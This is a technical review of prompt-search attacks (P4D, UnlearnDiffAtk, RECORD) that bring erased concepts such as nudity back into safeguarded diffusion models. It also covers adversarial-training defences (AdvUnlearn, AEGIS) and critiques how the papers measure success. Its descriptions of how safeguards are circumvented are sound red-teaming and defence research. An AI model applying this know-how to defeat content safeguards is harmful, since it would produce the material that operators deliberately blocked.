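Chin and colleagues looked for starting prompts on which a safeguard appeared to work among 854 nudity prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They made three pictures from each prompt with the unerased model and three with the safeguarded one. They kept a prompt only if a detector flagged at least one picture from the unerased model and none from the safeguarded model, so the success rate before the attack is zero by design. After the attack has searched for a new prompt, the safeguarded model makes three pictures from it, and the attack counts as a success if at least one is flagged.

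A prompt that brings back the concept in only 20 percent of pictures has a 49 percent chance of doing so at least once in three tries, which is enough to count as successful. Most of the prompts that P4D found were more reliable than that. In a test on ten new seeds, successful prompts for ESD worked on an average of 7.4 seeds with P4D-N and 7.3 with P4D-K, although the standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6 suggest that some worked on far fewer. Multiplying P4D-N's success rate of 50.65 percent by 0.74 gives a rough rate per picture of 38 percent, which is the better figure to compare with papers that report success per picture.

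The filter also gives each safeguard its own set of prompts, so the success rates are a poor way to rank safeguards. The tests of ESD and SLD-STRONG began with the same 854 prompts and the same unerased model. ESD blocked 361 prompts that made the unerased model produce nudity, while SLD-STRONG blocked only 112, so SLD-STRONG must have failed on at least 249 such prompts before any attack. P4D-N then succeeded for 50.65 percent of ESD's prompts and 34.03 percent of SLD-STRONG's. Despite the higher success rate against it, ESD still blocked about 178 prompts after the attack, compared with about 74 for SLD-STRONG.

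### False positives

The detectors used to count successes make mistakes. Chin and colleagues counted an image as a success if NudeNet, a nudity classifier, scored it above 0.45. For French horns they used an image classifier, and for cars an object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.7. The car detector was right on only about 80 percent of a standard set of photographs.

Chin and colleagues had people check every flagged picture. In the nudity test on ESD, 6.70 percent of the pictures flagged for P4D-N were false positives, as were 4.82 percent for P4D-K. The share was 15 percent when they only inserted random tokens into the original prompt and 31 percent when they used random tokens alone. For French horns, the share with random tokens alone was 96.15 percent, which is what 25 mistakes out of 26 would give. They attribute these errors to random prompts producing odd pictures, unlike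 those the detectors learned from.

The main P4D rates seem to include this correction already. P4D-N's 50.65 percent does not correspond to a whole number of the 361 prompts, but 196 prompts is 54.29 percent, and reducing that by 6.70 percent of itself gives 50.65. The same calculation turns 179 prompts, or 49.58 percent, into P4D-K's 47.19. The correction is only approximate, because the mistakes are a share of pictures and the successes are a share of prompts. A prompt with one false alarm and one real success should still count as a success.

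Some of the other P4D figures look uncorrected. The rates for 8-token and 32-token prompts on ESD correspond to exactly 198 and 213 of 361 prompts. The comparable count for 16 tokens is therefore 196, and the gap between 8 and 16 tokens almost disappears. The rate for the PEZ baseline that predicts the added noise corresponds to exactly 96 prompts, so P4D-N's lead over it was probably a little larger than the published percentages suggest.

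People checked only the pictures that the detectors flagged. Pictures in which a detector missed the concept still count as failures, so the true rates could also be higher.

### P4D against simpler attempts

The table compares P4D's main results with three baselines that need no gradients. "Random prompt" means 16 random tokens, "shuffled" means the original words in a random order, and "random insertions" means random tokens in the positions that P4D-K would optimise. The last column counts a starting prompt as a success if either version of P4D worked. For SLD and negative prompts, the safeguard was on during P4D's search.

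| Test | Starting prompts | Random prompt | Shuffled | Random insertions | P4D-N | P4D-K | Either P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 361 | 0.95% | 11.36% | 14.13% | 50.65% | 47.19% | 66.58% |
| Nudity, SLD-MAX | 204 | 8.21% | 27.74% | 22.94% | 25.67% | 38.69% | 52.66% |
| Nudity, SLD-STRONG | 112 | 10.55% | 21.96% | 23.12% | 34.03% | 37.84% | 55.29% |
| Nudity, negative prompts | 209 | 2.64% | 11.44% | 18.24% | 25.44% | 20.36% | 40.98% |
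| All I2P categories, SLD-MAX | 1,667 | 12.45% | 21.96% | 18.93% | 22.05% | 25.54% | 40.93% |
| Cars, ESD | 91 | 4.68% | 22.47% | 22.71% | 40.42% | 34.87% | 56.64% |
| French horns, ESD | 200 | 0.50% | 14.65% | 18.85% | 62.62% | 29.50% | 72.74% |

On ESD, the search clearly improves the attack. Even P4D-K, which keeps the original words, succeeds more than three times as often on nudity as random insertions do.

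The main results on SLD-MAX are much weaker. Shuffling the words of the original prompt beat P4D-N, which used 3,000 gradient updates, on nudity, and across all I2P categories the two methods were nearly level, at 21.96 and 22.05 percent. P4D-N reached 40.98 percent on nudity when the safeguard was off during the search.

Two more of Chin and colleagues' baselines search for a prompt without using the safeguarded model. One is the original PEZ, which looks for a prompt that CLIP matches to a picture. It succeeded for 12.47 percent of the nudity prompts on ESD. The other uses Textual Inversion to learn a new embedding for the concept from three pictures at a time and places it after the words "a photo of". It succeeded for 11.91 percent on ESD and for 35.71 percent on SLD-STRONG, where it did slightly better than P4D-N. This may be because an attacker gains a lot from gradients through the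 weights that ESD edited, whereas SLD edits no weights, so a prompt found on the unerased model already has a fair chance of working.

The random and shuffled baselines had fewer attempts than P4D, though. They make one prompt for each starting prompt, whereas P4D uses image checks to choose among 60 candidates. A fairer control would draw 60 random prompts and choose among them in the same way. The "either" column has a similar advantage because it combines two searches but is compared with single attempts.

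### UnlearnDiffAtk's 142 nudity prompts

Random tokens did far better when Zhang and colleagues allowed repeated attempts. Their nudity test on ESD uses 142 prompts from I2P, each with the seed and guidance scale specified there. Without an attack, 29 of the 142 prompts produced nudity, a pre-attack rate of 20.42 percent, although Zhang and colleagues write that they had first confirmed that the erased models could not produce the concept from the original prompts.

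The ASR still includes those 29 prompts. The last two columns of the table exclude them to show what the attacks themselves achieved, assuming that the same 29 prompts count as successes in every row.

| Attempt | Successes out of 142 | Published ASR | New successes | Share of the 113 prompts that had resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 29 | 20.42% | | |
| Random tokens, 40 attempts | 82 | 57.75% | 53 | 46.9% |
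| P4D | 99 | 69.71% | 70 | 61.9% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 108 | 76.05% | 79 | 69.9% |

UnlearnDiffAtk broke about 70 percent of the prompts that had resisted, and random tokens broke 47 percent. With the gradient, UnlearnDiffAtk broke 26 more prompts than random tokens did, a gain of 23 percentage points. The gradient attack with P4D's loss broke 17 more, a gain of 15 points. If the gradient attacks succeeded on every prompt that random tokens broke, UnlearnDiffAtk also broke 26 of the 60 prompts that random tokens did not.

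The assumption is safe enough for the two attacks because it follows from the definition of the ASR, but it is less certain for random tokens. If Zhang and colleagues retested all 142 prompts with random tokens, some of the original 29 might have stopped working. In that case, random tokens produced more than 53 new successes, and the gradient's contribution was smaller.

False positives would have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues also used NudeNet and report no human check. If false positives were as common as in Chin and colleagues' test on ESD, at 15 percent for random insertions and 5 percent for an optimised prompt, about 45 of the 53 new successes with random tokens would be real, and about 75 of UnlearnDiffAtk's 79. The gradient would then have added 30 prompts instead of 26.

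Changing the seed looks much less effective than changing the tokens only because the two are counted differently. Zhang and colleagues give a rate of 14.01 percent for random seeds, which is lower than the rate with no attack. They calculated the share of attempts that succeeded on each prompt and averaged the shares. For random tokens, they appear to have counted a prompt as a success if any of its 40 attempts worked. Under the random-seed rule, a prompt that worked on one attempt in 40 would have contributed 2.5 percent of a success.

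Comparing the two requires the share of prompts for which at least one new seed worked. That share is at least 14.01 percent, because the average success rate per prompt can't exceed the share of prompts with a rate above zero, but it could be much higher. If every prompt had the same 14 percent chance with each seed, more than 99 percent of prompts would work at least once in 40 attempts. Prompts differ a great deal, so the real figure must be lower, but some of the random tokens' success may come simply from generating another image.

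The original prompts did better with their I2P seeds than with the average new seed, probably because I2P pairs each prompt with a particular seed. Zhang and colleagues note that changing the seed may break this pairing.

They also tested 756 violence prompts and 727 illegal-activity prompts. The two attacks performed almost equally on these larger sets. On ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 611 of the violence prompts and P4D on 609. Across nine combinations of category and safeguard, UnlearnDiffAtk was ahead in five, P4D in three, and they tied in one. For these categories, the detector was Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images that Chin and colleagues describe as prone to flagging harmless ones.

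### Van Gogh's style and four objects

For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on paintings in 129 styles. They added the lenient count, which accepts his style among the first three guesses, because the strict one missed some pictures that looked like his work. The object tests use the first guess of a standard classifier. There are 50 prompts for the style and 50 for each object. The table gives the results on ESD, with the prompts that had worked before the attack removed in the last column. (A tench is a freshwater fish.)

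| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | UnlearnDiffAtk, prompts that had resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, first guess | 2% | 30% | 32% | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Van Gogh, first three guesses | 16% | 78% | 76% | 30 of 42 (71%) |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 25 of 48 (52%) |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% | 17 of 49 (35%) |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 11 of 49 (22%) |

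Few prompts succeed before the attack, so removing them changes the rates little. Both attacks greatly raise the rates for every concept. Zhang and colleagues ran the random-token baseline only for nudity, so it is unknown how much of this rise requires gradients.

The lenient rule raises UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on Van Gogh from 32 to 76 percent, and the rate without an attack from 2 to 16 percent. So even without an attack, the classifier detects a resemblance to his style in some of the ESD model's pictures. The attacked pictures probably range from convincing imitations to loose resemblances, and a single percentage can't show that range.

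UnlearnDiffAtk's lead of 32 to 30 percent is a difference of one prompt out of 50, and on the lenient count P4D leads by one prompt. With that many prompts, a rate of 32 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 21 to 46 percent, so neither lead is evidence that one attack is better at restoring styles.

UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage over P4D is somewhat clearer on objects. It leads on all four ESD models by two to four prompts each, and across the four it succeeded on 87 of 200 prompts to P4D's 76. On models edited with Forget-Me-Not, the other erasure method tested, P4D was ahead by one prompt for churches, and the attacks tied for parachutes and garbage trucks. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their attack consistently beats P4D on objects therefore isn't quite true for Forget-Me-Not.

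Forget-Me-Not is also much easier to attack. Without an attack, its models still produced the erased object for 40 to 52 percent of prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to between 96 and 100 percent. The strict rates for Van Gogh's style were as follows.

| Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| Concept Ablation | 12% | 68% | 77% |
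| UCE | 62% | 98% | 94% |

UCE's 94 percent attack success rate is the best example of why the pre-attack rate should be reported too, since 31 of the 47 successes needed no attack. The 77 percent for Concept Ablation must be a misprint or come from a different number of prompts, because 50 prompts can only give even percentages.

### RECORD's test

Beerens and colleagues compared all three attacks on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, most of them edited with methods that Zhang and colleagues had not attacked. They used the same Stable Diffusion 2.1 classifier as for their soft prompts, rather than a separate detector for each kind of concept. The classifier had to pick the right label from 50 for styles and objects, but from only four for nudity. They also added an empty label for pictures that fitted none of the others.

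Each rate is the share of *pictures* that the classifier assigned to the erased concept, out of 500 (ten from each of 50 prompts). The table gives all 25 results on models without adversarial training. EraseDiff, like SalUn, fine-tunes the denoiser.

| Erased concept | Erasure method | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | ESD | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
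| Van Gogh | Forget-Me-Not | 17.6% | 27.2% | 25.4% | 76.8% |
| Van Gogh | Concept Ablation | 32.2% | 49.8% | 17.0% | 94.0% |
| Van Gogh | SPM | 45.4% | 54.8% | 34.6% | 95.6% |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 52.8% | 67.2% | 42.8% | 97.6% |
| Church | EraseDiff | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.6% | 61.2% |
| Church | ESD | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| Church | SalUn | 4.4% | 28.8% | 5.4% | 71.4% |
| Church | ScissorHands | 1.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
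| Church | SPM | 84.6% | 51.6% | 22.8% | 92.2% |
| Garbage truck | EraseDiff | 20.4% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 6.2% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 38.8% |
| Garbage truck | SalUn | 9.0% | 21.0% | 17.0% | 58.0% |
| Garbage truck | ScissorHands | 9.2% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Garbage truck | SPM | 28.4% | 35.8% | 29.2% | 66.4% |
| Parachute | EraseDiff | 3.8% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| Parachute | ESD | 0.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 44.6% |
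| Parachute | SalUn | 1.2% | 20.6% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| Parachute | ScissorHands | 2.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Parachute | SPM | 29.8% | 15.6% | 6.8% | 60.4% |
| Nudity | EraseDiff | 7.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Nudity | ESD | 49.2% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 70.6% |
| Nudity | SalUn | 1.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Nudity | ScissorHands | 2.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| Nudity | SPM | 49.6% | 28.8% | 2.5% | 69.0% |

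RECORD has the highest rate of the three attacks in 22 of the 25 tests, often by a wide margin. Small gaps between P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk mean little here, since ten pictures from one prompt are not ten independent results. (UnlearnDiffAtk's 2.5 percent in the last row must also be a slip, as 500 pictures can't give it.)

### Why the older attacks scored so much lower

On ESD with Van Gogh's style erased, P4D's success rate was 30 percent in Zhang and colleagues' strict count and 6.6 percent here. UnlearnDiffAtk's rates were 32 and 5.4 percent, respectively. The two set-ups share little beyond the erasure method and the erased style.

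The prompt is probably the biggest difference. Zhang and colleagues put three new tokens in front of a complete prompt that named Van Gogh and described a scene. In the 64-token searches that Beerens and colleagues ran, P4D had to find the whole prompt, and UnlearnDiffAtk could change even the few words it began with. Zhang and colleagues designed UnlearnDiffAtk to make a small change to a prompt that already describes most of the intended image, so its poor result on a 64-token search isn't surprising.

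Counting pictures instead of prompts could also account for a large part of the fall. P4D's 6.6 percent is 33 pictures, which could have come from as few as four of the 50 prompts or as many as 33. If 33 prompts each worked once, the success rate would be 66 percent under a rule that accepts any success in ten pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk's 27 pictures could have come from between three and 27 prompts. The published rate doesn't show where in these ranges the true counts fall.

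New seeds matter for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues test an attack with the seed that belongs to the prompt, whereas Beerens and colleagues give it a full score only if it works from ten different noise samples. Chin and colleagues found that P4D's successful prompts for ESD failed on about a quarter of new seeds. A similar failure rate here would reduce a rate of 30 percent to about 22 percent, still far above 6.6 percent. However, Chin and colleagues used nudity prompts, and styles could be more sensitive to the seed.

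The change of classifier is a less likely cause. A much stricter classifier should also detect Van Gogh's style less often when nobody attacks the model. The new one detected it in 3.4 percent of unattacked pictures from ESD, compared with 2 percent on Zhang and colleagues' strict count and 16 percent on their lenient one. Its rates for Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation also lie between the strict and lenient ones. For UCE, its rate is below both, at 52.8 percent compared with 62 and 78. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the new classifier rejects most of what the old one accepted.

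Without an attack, the new classifier labels 49.2 percent of ESD's pictures as nudity, more than twice the pre-attack rate in Zhang and colleagues' test. The higher rate could be a classifier error, since a classifier that must choose from a handful of labels could easily label a clothed person as nudity. Different prompts could also explain it.

Nobody seems to have changed these conditions one at a time. Running UnlearnDiffAtk with its usual three tokens in Beerens and colleagues' test, and counting both pictures and prompts, would show how much of the fall comes from the longer search.

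### Attacks that do worse than no attack

UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate is below the rate with no attack in 14 of the 25 tests, P4D's in eight and RECORD's in three. This can happen because Beerens and colleagues judge only the prompt that the search returns. It could not happen under Zhang and colleagues' rule, which counts a prompt that works before the attack as a success whatever the search does to it.

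Churches erased with SPM are the clearest case of an attack scoring lower than the plain prompt. The plain prompt produced a church in 84.6 percent of pictures, so the erasure had barely worked. P4D discarded that prompt, started from 64 random tokens and reached 51.6 percent, while UnlearnDiffAtk reached 22.8 percent. A search can lower its loss from a very poor starting point and still finish with a prompt that works less well than the word "church", so these lower rates don't mean that attacking the model made it safer.

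Anyone testing a model would keep the plain prompt as a candidate and use whichever prompt worked better. Counted that way, P4D's success rate would be at least 84.6 percent for churches on SPM and at least 49.2 percent for nudity on ESD. RECORD's advantage would shrink from 41 points to 8 on churches and from 33 to 21 on nudity.

### How far the tenfold claim holds

Beerens and colleagues say in their introduction that RECORD beats the state of the art "by 10x on attack success rate", but its advantage is usually much smaller. Across RECORD's 25 rates, the median is about 2.2 times the rate of the better of the two older attacks on the same model. The claim is close to true for Van Gogh's style on ESD, where RECORD's rate is 9.7 times P4D's, but the next largest ratio is 3.9. Ratios above ten occur only in two separate tests on AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training.

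RECORD is more than ten times as successful as UnlearnDiffAtk in nine of the 25 tests, but it is never more than ten times as successful as P4D. P4D is usually the stronger of the two in these tests, so "state of the art" in the claim should mean P4D.

Ratios also understate some of these results. P4D scored 67.2 percent on UCE, so even a perfect attack could not have reached 1.5 times its rate. RECORD scored 97.6 percent, a large improvement of 30 percentage points, but as a ratio it looks like one of the weakest results in the table.

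RECORD did worse than at least one of the older attacks in three tests: garbage trucks on ScissorHands, nudity on EraseDiff and nudity on SalUn. Its success rates there were low, at 1.0, 2.4 and 9.0 percent. The ScissorHands model can evidently still make churches, though perhaps not from anything a person could type. No attack in the table produced a church in more than 8.6 percent of pictures, but Beerens and colleagues' soft prompts, with the same loss, produced one in 64.6 percent.

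## Erasure methods built or tested to withstand these attacks

ESD trains a model to avoid a concept when the prompt names it, and the attacks find other prompts that still produce it. An obvious response is to search for such prompts during erasure and train the model on them too. This is *adversarial training*, which researchers had already used for years to protect image classifiers. The program attacks the current model, trains it on the prompts the attack found, and then attacks the updated model.

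*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to concept erasure in a method called AdvUnlearn. Largely the same group developed UnlearnDiffAtk.

### The attack inside the training

Each of AdvUnlearn's 1,000 training rounds starts with an attack and ends with an update to the weights.

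1. The program puts a soft prompt in front of the concept's name and adjusts it for 30 gradient steps to lower P4D's loss. The result is an adversarial prompt c*, to which the current model responds more as the unerased model responds to the name.
2. It computes ESD's loss for c* instead of the name, which trains the model to avoid the concept for this prompt as well.
3. It adds a retention term, which penalises any change in the model's predictions for five harmless prompts, and updates the weights to lower the sum.

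The quantity to minimise in each update is

L_ESD(c*) + γ E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_r) − ε_orig(z_t, t, c_r)‖²

where c_r is a harmless prompt and γ sets the weight of the retention term. The harmless prompts come from a list of 243, all of the form "a photo of" some object. In the earlier toy example, an attack might raise the erased model's prediction from −0.1 to 0.4. The update pulls the prediction for that prompt back towards −0.1, and the next round looks for another prompt that still works.

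The inner attack uses a soft prompt to avoid the slow search over tokens, but it still takes up most of the training time. On one A6000 GPU, each round takes 78.57 seconds and the full training takes about 22 hours. Replacing the attack's 30 steps with a single large one cuts training to about three and a half hours, but raises UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on the nudity model from 21.13 to 28.87 percent.

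The form of the attack used in training also matters. When the soft prompt in training replaced the concept's name instead of preceding it, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 36.63 percent. The default training closely resembles the test, because UnlearnDiffAtk also puts its new tokens in front of an existing prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because its loss differs from the one in training. The loss does differ, but it is closely related to P4D's, and both attacks search the same kind of prompt here. Against the default training, P4D succeeded for 19.72 percent of the 142 prompts, two prompts fewer than UnlearnDiffAtk.

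### Success rates and image quality

A model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero. Papers on erasure therefore also report image quality, usually as the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which measures how much a model's pictures as a group differ from real photographs. An image classifier, Inception, converts each picture into a list of numbers. The program then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g):

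FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower value means the two groups are more alike. Zhang and colleagues computed it from 10,000 pictures, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They also report a CLIP score, which measures how well each picture matches its prompt (higher is better). The table gives their results for nudity.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
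|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

AdvUnlearn blocks the attack on 74 more of the 142 prompts than ESD does, and its FID is only 1.16 higher. SalUn blocks 14 more than AdvUnlearn, but its FID is twice that of the unerased model. ScissorHands and EraseDiff produce similar images whatever the prompt.

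AdvUnlearn has a far better FID than SalUn, but their CLIP scores are nearly equal, so AdvUnlearn's images may look natural while following the prompt almost as loosely as SalUn's. Tests with everyday captions are also a poor measure of damage to subjects close to the erased one, such as people in swimwear.

The trade-off arises because no set of weights serves only one concept. To stop every prompt that might bring back nudity, the model has to change how it responds to a wide range of inputs, including some that matter for ordinary pictures of people. The retention term limits these changes. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight, γ, from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score rose from 0.282 to 0.300, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate also rose, from 13.18 to 36.63 percent. They chose a γ of 0.3 for nudity.

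A language model screened the harmless prompts and removed any that seemed likely to produce nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate was 38.03 percent instead of 21.13 percent. Presumably, the unfiltered prompts trained the model to preserve some of what the rest of the training was meant to remove.

### Moving the erasure to the text encoder

AdvUnlearn's good results depend on which part of the model it trains. Zhang and colleagues first trained the denoiser, as ESD does, and then switched to the text encoder.

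| Method for nudity | Part trained | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training, no retention term | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adversarial training of the denoiser made it considerably more robust, but adding the retention term reversed most of that gain. When applied to the text encoder, plain ESD already stopped nearly every attack but ruined the images. AdvUnlearn restored most of the image quality, with a moderate loss of robustness. One likely reason the text encoder gave better results is that every typed prompt passes through it, so editing it can change how prompts are interpreted without changing how the denoiser generates images.

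AdvUnlearn had to train all 12 layers of the encoder for nudity, because UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded for 72.54 percent of prompts when only the first layer was trained. Training the first layer was enough for styles and objects. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 2 percent against AdvUnlearn and 36 percent against ESD when the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, and 6 percent against AdvUnlearn and 60 percent against ESD when it was churches. AdvUnlearn also had a better FID than ESD in both cases.

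The edited encoder also works in other models that use the same kind of encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the attack success rate on nudity from 95.74 to 16.20 percent without further training. It helped less in two models that users had fine-tuned: the rate fell from 90.14 to 61.27 percent in DreamShaper and from 83.10 to 42.96 percent in Protogen.

### Soft prompts that skip the encoder

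The text-encoder version keeps the original denoiser, so a soft prompt that restores the concept must exist, as Beerens and colleagues point out. For Van Gogh's style, one such prompt is the original encoder's output for his name, which produces the same predictions as the unerased model and therefore a P4D loss of zero.

Their soft-prompt search, which optimises the encoder's output, found a solution in most cases. With the better of its two losses, it brought back Van Gogh's style in 92.8 percent of pictures, churches in 100 percent and garbage trucks in 96.2 percent, but parachutes in only 46.6 percent. For parachutes, the search missed a solution that existed. Classifier error doesn't explain the low figure, because the classifier recognised a parachute in 99.4 percent of the pictures from the same attack on ESD.

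The attack from *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* adds a soft prompt earlier, as a new word embedding that still goes through the edited encoder. Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded against AdvUnlearn for 28 percent of Van Gogh prompts, 36 percent of church prompts and 39.44 percent of nudity prompts. These rates are well above UnlearnDiffAtk's but well below those for vectors that skip the encoder, although the two papers count successes differently. AdvUnlearn's encoder thus offers some protection against unusual embeddings.

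### RECORD against AdvUnlearn

Hard prompts are a fairer test of this defence because they can't skip the encoder. Beerens and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn's published models in the same way as the other erased models and again counted pictures. The last column repeats RECORD's rates on ESD for comparison.

| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD | RECORD on ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
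| Van Gogh | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 33.0% | 64.0% |
| Church | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| Garbage truck | 0.2% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| Parachute | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 35.6% | 44.6% |
| Nudity | 38.4% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 39.2% | 70.6% |

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk had success rates of 7 percent or below on Van Gogh's style and churches, while RECORD reached 33 percent on the style and 57 percent on churches. A developer who had run only the two older attacks would have thought both concepts were nearly erased.

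RECORD still succeeded less often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD for four of the five concepts. The exception was garbage trucks, for which P4D also succeeded more often against AdvUnlearn than against ESD. With 16 tokens instead of 64, RECORD's success rate on garbage trucks rose further against AdvUnlearn, to 63.8 percent, compared with 26.2 percent against ESD. Adversarial training evidently doesn't improve robustness for every concept.

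The nudity result needs more caution. RECORD's 39.2 percent is only four pictures out of 500 above the rate without an attack, so the attack had almost no effect at this length. With 32 tokens it reached 51.6 percent, 13 points above the rate without an attack. As with ESD, classifier error may partly explain why that no-attack rate is so high.

AdvUnlearn's training may explain why RECORD succeeded against it. The attack used in training always keeps the concept's name and changes only what comes before it, so the model learns to resist prompts of that form. RECORD starts from random tokens, and Beerens and colleagues found that its prompts stay far from the concept's name in prompt embedding space. But P4D also started from random tokens in this test and mostly failed, so RECORD also needed a better search or more computation to succeed.

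### Defences from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods are meant to give similar protection by editing the denoiser. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that ESD fails partly because it pushes the model away from a single word. After ESD erased nudity, the denoiser's predictions changed a good deal for the word "naked" but little for looser synonyms.

AEGIS keeps AdvUnlearn's inner attack and also optimises the concept that ESD's formula steers away from. In place of the fixed name c, it uses an embedding c′, which it adjusts in every round to reduce

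‖ε_orig(c′) − ε_θ(c)‖² + ‖ε_orig(c′) − ε_orig(c)‖²

(leaving out z_t and t). This keeps c′ close to the name's meaning in both the original model and the current one. Li and colleagues interpret c′ as lying near the centre of a cluster of related words, so that moving away from it affects the whole cluster. Their evidence for the cluster is suggestive, but the optimised embedding clearly matters, since UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity was 8.45 percent with it and 52.11 percent without it.

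AEGIS also replaces the list of harmless prompts with a limit on how far the weights may move. If an update would move the weights further in the direction they have already moved, AEGIS removes some or all of that part of the update. The limit starts at zero strength and tightens during training, so the early rounds can erase freely.

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) erases a concept without training the model. It runs the model once with a prompt for the concept and once with a harmless prompt, and finds internal activations that respond more strongly to the concept. During generation, it overwrites those activations with stored values from harmless prompts. Preparation takes about five minutes. Anyone who runs the model can skip the overwriting, just as they can leave out a negative prompt.

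The table adds two methods from 2025 that these papers used for comparison. STEREO first searches for embeddings that bring the concept back, then trains against them. TRCE trains in two stages but, according to Sun and colleagues, has no explicit defence against adversarial attacks. All models are versions of Stable Diffusion, and a dash marks a rate missing from the comparison.

| Method | Version | Concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | Tested by | Attack prompts |
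|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 1.4 | Nudity | – | 12.06% | 8.45% | 17.43 | Li and colleagues | Probably new searches |
| AEGIS | 1.4 | Van Gogh | – | 36% | 12% | 17.25 | Li and colleagues | Probably new searches |
| AEGIS | 1.4 | Church | – | 28% | 6% | 19.06 | Li and colleagues | Probably new searches |
| STEREO | 1.4 | Nudity | – | 45.77% | 14.08% | 18.27 | Li and colleagues | Probably new searches |
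| STEREO | 1.5 | Nudity | 1.27% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 25.96 | Sun and colleagues | Probably reused |
| TRCE | 1.5 | Nudity | 5.34% | 0.00% | 1.98% | 17.16 | Sun and colleagues | Probably reused |
| ActErase | 1.5 | Nudity | 1.90% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 16.65 | Sun and colleagues | Probably reused |

AEGIS's lead over AdvUnlearn is smaller than its paper suggests. Li and colleagues compare AEGIS with the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, which edits the denoiser and has an attack success rate of 64.79 percent on nudity, but the FID they list for it, 19.34, belongs to the text-encoder version. AEGIS still does better than the text-encoder version on nudity, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 8.45 percent of the time against AEGIS and 21.13 percent against AdvUnlearn. But AEGIS does worse on Van Gogh's style, at 12 percent compared with 2 percent, and ties on churches. AdvUnlearn's FID is also slightly better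 for Van Gogh's style and churches. AEGIS does have the advantage of an edited denoiser, which still applies when a soft prompt skips the text encoder, though how much this helps would need testing.

Among the paper's other Van Gogh figures, the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rates for AGE, RECE and RECELER exactly repeat those for Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and ESD, which suggests a copying error.

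### New searches and reused prompts

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are white-box attacks only if the prompt search runs on the model under test. Reusing prompts found on another model takes much less compute, but it tests whether those prompts transfer, so a defence can pass simply because it differs from the model used in the search.

Sun and colleagues probably reused prompts. They describe counting pictures with exposed body parts before and after erasure, which suggests that the same prompts went to both models. Nearly all their rates for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are also whole numbers out of 101 or 103, whichever method they tested. (ActErase's 0.06 percent must be a slip, since one success in about 100 would already be 1 percent.)

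The strongest evidence is UnlearnDiffAtk's poor result on ESD. Its success rate in the test was 27.18 percent, lower than the 34.92 percent for ordinary prompts without any attack, whereas searches on ESD itself have succeeded more than 70 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues define the attack as an optimisation through the erased model, and they appear to have run new searches, at least for P4D. Their P4D rates on the older methods are higher than those in the AdvUnlearn paper (for ESD, 87.94 percent compared with 71.27 percent), so they didn't copy these figures from it. Their UnlearnDiffAtk rates for the same methods are identical to AdvUnlearn's, so they probably copied those.

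The two papers disagree widely about methods that both of them tested on nudity.

| Method | P4D, Li and colleagues | P4D, Sun and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 87.94% | 62.38% | 73.24% | 27.18% |
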